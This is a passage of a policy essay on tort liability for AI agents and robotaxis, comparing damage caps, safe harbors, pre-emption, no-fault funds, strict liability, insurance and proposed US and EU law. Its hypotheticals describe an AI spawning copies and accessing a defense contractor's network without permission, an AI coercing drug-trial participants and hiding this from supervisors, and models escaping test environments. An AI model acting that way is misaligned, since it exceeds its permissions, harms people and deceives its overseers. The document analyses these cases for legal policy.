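Companies with plenty of money also escape paying for many kinds of harm. The simplest reason is that the loss is too small to be worth a claim. Amir and colleagues give the example of Joe, whose airline won't refund a $50 ticket. A lawyer would charge him $500, so he gives up. If an AI adviser could prepare the claim for $10, he would have a reason to pursue it. Software agents might therefore add to this problem but also reduce it by making small claims cheap to bring.

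Arbitration clauses usually discourage small claims, but they can backfire on the company. The company often has to pay a fee for each arbitration, so lawyers have learned to file thousands of claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with about 5,000 couriers, which meant roughly $9.5 million in fees before any hearing. Mass filing requires an organized law firm and a large group of clients, which most customers with a $20 complaint don't have.

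Developers also often avoid liability for purely financial losses. Suppose a software agent deletes a warehouse's order database. The warehouse spends $100,000 restoring it, and 300 shops that miss deliveries lose $2,000 of profit each, or $600,000 in all. The warehouse's contract with the developer limits damages to $60,000. The shops have no contract with the developer, and without one, courts generally reject negligence claims for lost profits alone. The developer pays $60,000 of the $700,000 in losses, or about 9%.

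A reasonable argument for refusing the shops' claims is that their customers may have bought the same goods from other shops. If those shops gained $400,000 of the lost profit, the net loss to society was $300,000 and the developer paid 20% of that, which is still much too little to make it careful.

Some victims can't prove what caused their loss. Suppose a health chatbot wrongly tells 100 people with an early cancer to wait, and the delay cuts their chance of survival from 40 percent to 20 percent, so 20 more of them will die. Under the traditional rule, each family has to show that the patient would probably have lived with the right advice. None of them can, because the chance of survival was only 40 percent even with that advice, so the company owes nothing for the 20 additional deaths. Some states let families recover for the lost chance of survival, but many of these patients won't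 suspect the chatbot. Other claims fail because the law requires intent to harm, and no person had that intent.

The fear of losing customers makes up for this only when people notice the error. A traveler who misses a refund because of a chatbot may complain to everyone she knows, but a patient may recommend a product without ever learning that its advice was wrong.

### Giving agents their own companies

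One proposal would make it much easier to identify who is responsible for an agent, but could reduce what the victim collects. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the law to create "A-corps", companies that people own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold money, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Every action by its agents would carry a digital certificate that traces back to the A-corp and its registered human owner.

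They describe a homeowner who asks an AI to improve a slow internet connection. The AI starts 17 copies of itself and brings in several other companies' agents, and one of them connects the house to a defense contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision. With an A-corp, investigators could follow the certificates.

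Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability for owners of AI agents, who would normally lose no more than they had put in. They argue that making owners pay for harm they couldn't practicably have prevented doesn't deter anything. They also think limited liability would encourage owners to register their agents. They are open to changing the rule if experience shows that owners should pay more.

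Suppose an owner puts $5,000 into an A-corp, and its agent destroys a stranger's business records, worth $80,000. The stranger can collect at most $5,000. If she could never have traced the agent without the A-corp, she is $5,000 better off. If she could have found the owner, proved him careless and collected from his savings or insurance, limited liability may cost her $75,000.

The argument about deterrence leaves out the owner's decision to use the agent at all. He may not be able to foresee what 17 copies will do, but he can choose a less powerful agent, give it a narrower task or do the job himself. He has less reason to consider any of these if the most he can lose is $5,000. Arbel and colleagues also expect the AI systems running an A-corp to obey the law because damages would use up the money they need for their goals. That incentive weakens in the same way once the possible harm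 exceeds the company's money.

Arbel and colleagues rely partly on courts to deal with owners who put too little money into their companies. A court can "pierce the veil" and make an owner pay personally, for instance if he mixes his own money with the company's or uses the company for fraud. Too little capital alone may not be enough. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a cab hit a pedestrian. The cab belonged to one of ten companies with the same shareholder, each with just two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. New York's highest court held that this arrangement didn't by itself make the shareholder personally liable. Someone with a hundred agents might divide them among a hundred A-corps, although Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage it.

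Limited liability would change little for a large company, which already has it. It would most affect individuals and small firms whose own assets are now at risk.

### Five kinds of harm compared

No one has published payout ratios for AI agents, so the ratios below are rough judgments. Medical and legal advice is hard to place because the two parts of the safety bar may be wrong in opposite directions. A provider that never pays damages for bad advice will spend too little on improving it. But many users would otherwise have no adviser, and a tool that is often wrong may still leave them better off. Rules that require a licensed lawyer's oversight can keep such a tool off the market even when its provider faces little liability.

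| Kind of harm | Likely payout ratio | Likely error in the bar | Data or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi injury | About 1, and higher for some severe injuries | Starting threshold somewhat too strict, mainly for new companies; further care about right or slightly excessive | Data on crash rates; limited data on payouts, from one reported settlement and experiments with judges; reasoning for the direction |
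| Customer-service error | Below 0.1 where few customers claim | Too loose, unless customers notice and leave | Reasoning, with a few decided cases such as Moffatt's |
| Data loss | About 0.1 to 0.2 for a large loss under a contract cap; close to 1 for a small one within it | Too loose for large losses and for outsiders | Reasoning from common contract terms and an invented example |
| Medical or legal advice | Near 0 for a start-up with a waiver; much higher for an insured hospital or law firm | Further care too loose; starting threshold could be wrong either way | Data on the waivers in legal services' terms; reasoning for the rest |
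| Mass catastrophe | At most the company's assets divided by the harm, so 0.1 or less in the epidemic example | Far too loose | Reasoning only |

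## Changing the bar by law

Lawmakers who think a safety bar is wrong can change what a company pays for its agent's errors, change what the people the agent replaces pay for theirs, or set a bar directly by regulation. Most proposals change c, the company's average cost per crash in the earlier formula for the company's limit. A few change d, the average liability cost of a human driver's crash. For the illustrative fleet, the company's limit is 50 crashes when c is $1 million and 100 when c is $500,000, while the risk-based bar is 180.

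### Caps on punitive damages

A cap lowers c by cutting the rare, very large awards. One example is Florida's three-to-one limit, which is at issue in Tesla's appeal in the Benavides case. The state attorneys general who support Tesla argue that excessive punitive damages deter innovation that benefits society.

Florida state senator Tom Leek tried to go further with SB 1616, which would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee on March 13, 2026, but Electrek reports that Leek can file it again next session.

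A cap makes little difference to an ordinary claim. In the earlier settlement example, capping the rare $2 million punitive award at $1.35 million, three times the average compensation, would lower the settlement only from $425,000 to about $414,000. The cap matters much more to a small company that a single verdict could bankrupt.

A cap is most harmful where companies usually escape paying, because it rules out the large multiplier needed to make up for victims who recover nothing. Electrek also objects to protecting a company that a judge had sanctioned for withholding crash data. Florida could address that objection by lifting the cap for companies that conceal evidence.

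### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a condition, such as following a technical standard or proving that its agent is safer than a person. It lowers c for companies that qualify. Geistfeld proposes one version, which would excuse fleets that are at least twice as safe as conventional cars.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from suits over their AI's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, uses it at work, but only if the developers publish technical documentation about it. The bill's text on congress.wiki would still allow claims of fraud and knowing misrepresentation. Pearson (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, would instead shield end users from negligence claims, because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. That would leave developers as the main defendants,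 but users would have less reason to check what their agents were doing.

A safe harbor can remove a company's legal reason to improve once it meets the standard. Suppose the law excused any fleet with no more than 50 crashes where human drivers would have 100. A company with 60 crashes would work hard to get down to 50, but one with 48 would have no legal reason to buy a $100,000 fix that would prevent three of its crashes, even if those three would do $1.5 million of harm.

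Lawmakers would do better to excuse a fleet with a good record from punitive damages only. The company would still pay for the harm in every crash, so it would still buy the fix. But even this version would help Waymo more than a new competitor, because proving a good record takes millions of miles of driving, which Waymo already has. The competitor is more likely to need the help, since the starting threshold is more likely to be too strict for it. Lawmakers could let new companies qualify by having a regulator approve their testing, if the regulator were able to judge it.

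### Federal pre-emption

Congress can pass a federal law that blocks injury suits under state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. For the claims it blocks, c falls to about zero, and the bar becomes whatever federal regulators require. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), for example, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked a patient's state-law claims over its safety.

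Regulators had reviewed that catheter in detail before anyone could sell it. Carmakers, by contrast, certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and those standards barely cover how well a computer drives. If Congress blocked suits over driverless cars without creating a stricter review, it would remove one check on their makers.

Companies that operate nationally generally like pre-emption because it gives them one set of rules. But many bills described as pre-emption would override state AI regulations, not ordinary injury suits. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)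 explains that, in exchange, large developers would have to follow published plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a federal duty of care on developers and pre-empt certain state AI rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the bill may still leave substantial room for general state laws, such as consumer protection laws. The RISE Act comes closer to pre-empting lawsuits, because it would expressly override state-law claims against the developers it protects.

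### No-fault funds

In 2019, law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a no-fault scheme for driverless cars. Once these cars made up a quarter of registered vehicles, their manufacturers would pay into a fund that compensated anyone the cars injured, without requiring proof of a defect. Victims would give up the right to sue, much as people injured by vaccines largely did in 1986.

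The change could raise or lower c. Manufacturers would no longer face punitive damages and would spend less on lawyers, but they would compensate many victims who could not have won compensation in court. A small company might value the certainty highly.

The way the fund charges manufacturers matters as much as the amount it pays victims. If ten manufacturers of equal size split the cost of every crash evenly, a company whose car caused $500,000 of harm would pay only $50,000 of it, so it would skip a $100,000 precaution that would have prevented the crash. Charging each company for its own cars' crashes avoids this problem.

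It doesn't avoid the problem that Shavell found with crashes between two driverless cars. If a crash causes a $50,000 loss and each side pays only $25,000 of it, neither side will spend $40,000 on a precaution that would prevent the crash, even though the precaution costs less than the total loss.

### Paying the state instead of the victim

Shavell would solve this by sending the damages to the state. Each manufacturer would pay the government $25,000 for the harm its car did to the people in the other car, and would recover this from its customers through a per-mile fee. Nobody would compensate the people in the cars, so they would also bear their own $25,000 loss. Each car's users would bear the full $50,000 loss, so they would want the $40,000 precaution. They would also give up trips that weren't worth the risk, because they would pay the full expected cost of crashes for each extra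 mile.

The same idea works for pedestrians. If a taxi company pays $400,000 to the state and the pedestrian it hits bears $400,000 of her own losses, both have the right incentive to avoid the accident.

She would also be left with a $400,000 loss and no claim, which is why few legislatures would adopt the rule. She could buy insurance in advance, but many people wouldn't, and a child can't. Shavell discusses the lack of compensation as an objection, and the role insurance would play.

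Shavell's rule would also give both sides a reason to hide a crash. Today an injured person reports a crash to get paid, but under the rule neither car's users would gain by reporting it, so the government would need the cars' own data to detect crashes. The rule is also meant for roads where nearly every car is autonomous. When Shavell wrote in 2019, estimates of when that would happen ranged from the late 2030s to the 2060s.

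### Strict liability

Strict liability raises c by removing reasonable care as a defense. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne suggests that even a careful company may be unable to eliminate the risk to outsiders. If so, removing this defense matters more for agents than for most products.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is a leading advocate of strict liability. Under negligence, a court has to decide what reasonable care means in a very technical field, and it will usually expect only well-established precautions. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that strict liability avoids that question and gives developers a reason to invent safety measures.

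The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants to change who pays as well. Its *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes treating the developer of a highly capable model as its manufacturer and letting courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. It would also void contracts that shift such a developer's liability onto other businesses. In the earlier example of the bank's payments agent, the developer would then owe $200,000 instead of $60,000.

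The robotaxi fleet is a counterexample to Weil's argument that strict liability would discourage innovation only when the innovation's risks exceed its expected benefits. Even if the fleet paid for exactly the harm it caused, it would stop at 100 crashes instead of 180, because it can't collect most of the value of preventing human drivers' crashes. Weil proposes subsidies, such as grants, tax credits or prizes, for benefits that a developer can't collect. Paying this fleet $40 million, equal to the harm that human drivers leave unpaid, would raise its limit to 180 crashes without weakening its incentive to prevent them.

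Lawmakers could also raise d by requiring human drivers to carry more insurance. If their insurers paid an average of $200,000 per crash instead of $100,000, the fleet's limit would rise from 100 to 120. California recently doubled its minimum coverage. The objection is that higher premiums fall hardest on poor drivers, and some of them would drive without insurance.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

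Raising damages has no effect on a company that can't pay them. Even large corporations facing many injury claims have often gone bankrupt and left victims with "pennies on the dollar", according to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. Compulsory insurance raises c for these companies by making them pay premiums now to cover losses they could never pay themselves. A minimum capital rule also raises c, by requiring companies to hold enough of their own money to pay damages, but it shuts out small companies that an insurer might have covered.

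Insurance gives a company a reason to do more testing only if the policy is large enough. The $300,000 testing program would halve the 2 percent risk of disaster at the bookkeeping start-up discussed earlier, reducing the insurer's expected claims by 1 percent of the policy limit. The program would therefore pay for itself only if the policy covered at least $30 million. With a $10 million policy, the start-up would save at most $100,000 in premiums, so it would skip the tests. Any saving also depends on the insurer noticing the tests and lowering the premium because of them.

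Weil favors insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to provide cover or investors to put up enough money. This gives a more cautious decision-maker a say before any harm happens. But some insurers already exclude AI from their policies. If no insurer would sell the required cover, the law would amount to a ban, even on useful agents.

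Capping liability is one way to keep the risk insurable. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends copying American nuclear law by making developers strictly liable for AI catastrophes, up to a limit, and protecting everyone else from liability. Trout argues that a cap gives up less than it seems, since no company can pay more than it owns. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make a very capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Weil's objection is a good reason not to set the cap below what a developer could actually pay.

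For losses too large for any insurer, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the chance of various disasters, and riskier runs would cost more. A developer could lower its fee by reducing the risk, whereas the nuclear program charged plants according to their maximum power output, however carefully operators ran them. Because developers would have a reason to give low estimates, Trout suggests leaving out a company's own answer when calculating its fee. The other experts could still be badly wrong, and Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

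### Punishing near misses

Weil's best-known proposal is for courts to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because nobody can collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the company or shuts down the courts. Courts would add punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the outcome could have been far worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks and pressures people into taking part, then hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

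0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

This would raise c enormously for dangerous systems and hardly at all for safe ones, as a risk-based bar requires. But $2 billion is the right award only if such a system was certain to reveal its flaw in a smaller accident and end up in court. If only one in ten did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for each such system it deployed. The award would have to be $20 billion to bring that expected payment back to $2 billion.

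The legal obstacles are serious. Weil accepts that punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness and that courts dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. Here the award would be 200 times the compensation. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement, but it couldn't override a constitutional limit on the ratio. A cap like Florida's would cut the $2 billion award to $30 million, so a state that adopted one to protect carmakers would also rule out Weil's plan unless it made an exception.

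Trout also doubts that juries could estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and thinks developers might see a powerful legal team as a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, if only implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. That is a fair answer to anyone who would rather have a regulator make the estimate, but it doesn't show that a jury's estimate would be reliable.

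Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* acknowledges this danger and suggests concentrating punitive damages on the kinds of accident whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

### The choices before Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better, and President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

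Relying on existing law leaves c unchanged. For a robotaxi company, c is close to the harm it causes, but for much office software, c is a small fraction of the harm. Eastland reports that few precedents address who pays when an agent goes rogue or how careful its developer has to be. The main federal hacking law also requires proof of intent, as Stanciuc notes, and such proof is hard to find when an agent acted on its own.

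Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close that gap. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, the day after a Senate hearing on rogue agents. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the hacking law to make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew or should have known that their agent could hack. Operators' liability would depend on knowledge and recklessness.

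The bill would have given prosecutors a plausible case over the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI had missed warnings that its models were leaving their test environments. Murphy also said executives could face prison. That threat works even when a company is too poor to pay damages, while raising c does not. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help a customer whose agent paid the wrong person. Hawley's call for new AI rules also puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

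Trahan's proposal is broader and stricter. On October 7 she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act (Targeted News Service). Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm by their agents even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that third parties could sue more easily, which would help people who have no contract with the developer. The draft is the clearest attempt in Congress to raise c for software agents, though it would have little effect on a developer with no money.

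An earlier bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, takes a middle course. It would treat AI systems as products and make developers pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care in their design, among other grounds. A company that only uses the AI could ask to leave the lawsuit if the developer is available and solvent, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* explains. If the developer has no money, the victim could still pursue the company using the AI, so the bill makes the search for a deep pocket an explicit legal rule. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that Hawley's AI bills would set back the industry and the economy. Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026.

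### The European directive

The European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product under the directive unless it is free open-source software developed outside a business.

As under American product liability, a victim has to show a defect, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Manufacturers can't use contracts to escape this liability, and they remain responsible for defects in updates they control.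 These rules raise c mainly by helping more victims win their cases.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them, but a warehouse that loses its order database has no claim under the directive, and neither do the shops it supplies. A customer whose bank agent sends her savings to a stranger can't claim under it either, because her loss is purely financial. These victims have to rely on national laws and contracts. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

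The directive therefore raises the safety bar more for robots, cars and health chatbots than for payments agents. Manufacturers may also escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available at the time. That could matter for AI, because developers often can't predict how their models will behave.

### Matching the correction to the harm

Suppose Congress multiplied all damages against AI companies by five. Each serious error by an office agent would cost its company $125,000 instead of $25,000. In the earlier example, that lowers the limit from 2,000 errors to 400, still more than twice the risk-based bar of 180. But a robotaxi company that already paid the full $500,000 per crash would now pay $2.5 million. Its limit would fall from 100 crashes to 20, so a fleet 75 percent safer than human drivers could not operate profitably.

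Halving all damages would instead raise the robotaxi limit to 200, fairly close to the risk-based 180, but the company would also skip some worthwhile precautions. The office agent's limit would rise to 4,000.

These changes fit the harms better:

| Kind of harm | Changes that fit | A change that would make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi injury | Full compensation, no punitive damages for fleets with a good record and no concealment, and more insurance for human drivers | A multiplier on all damages |
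| Customer-service error | Fines based on the number of customers harmed, whether or not they sue | Immunity for any agent more accurate than staff on average |
| Data loss | Limits on contract terms that excuse the developer, plus compulsory insurance | Pre-emption with no federal standard |
| Medical or legal advice | Compulsory insurance for paid services, with looser licensing rules where users would otherwise have no adviser | Complete immunity for developers |
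| Mass catastrophe | Insurance, risk-based fees or a regulator's approval before deployment | A low cap on liability |

Mass catastrophe is the one case where the law can't rely mainly on lawsuits, because the money has to be available, or the precaution in place, before the harm occurs. Weil's punitive damages could help if near misses are common, but a regulator can't assume they are.

Lawmakers will find it hard to write separate rules for separate agents, because the same general-purpose agent might answer a customer, delete a database and suggest a drug dose. They can instead base the rules on the kind of harm, as the European directive does when it covers the loss of a family's photographs but not the loss of a warehouse's orders.
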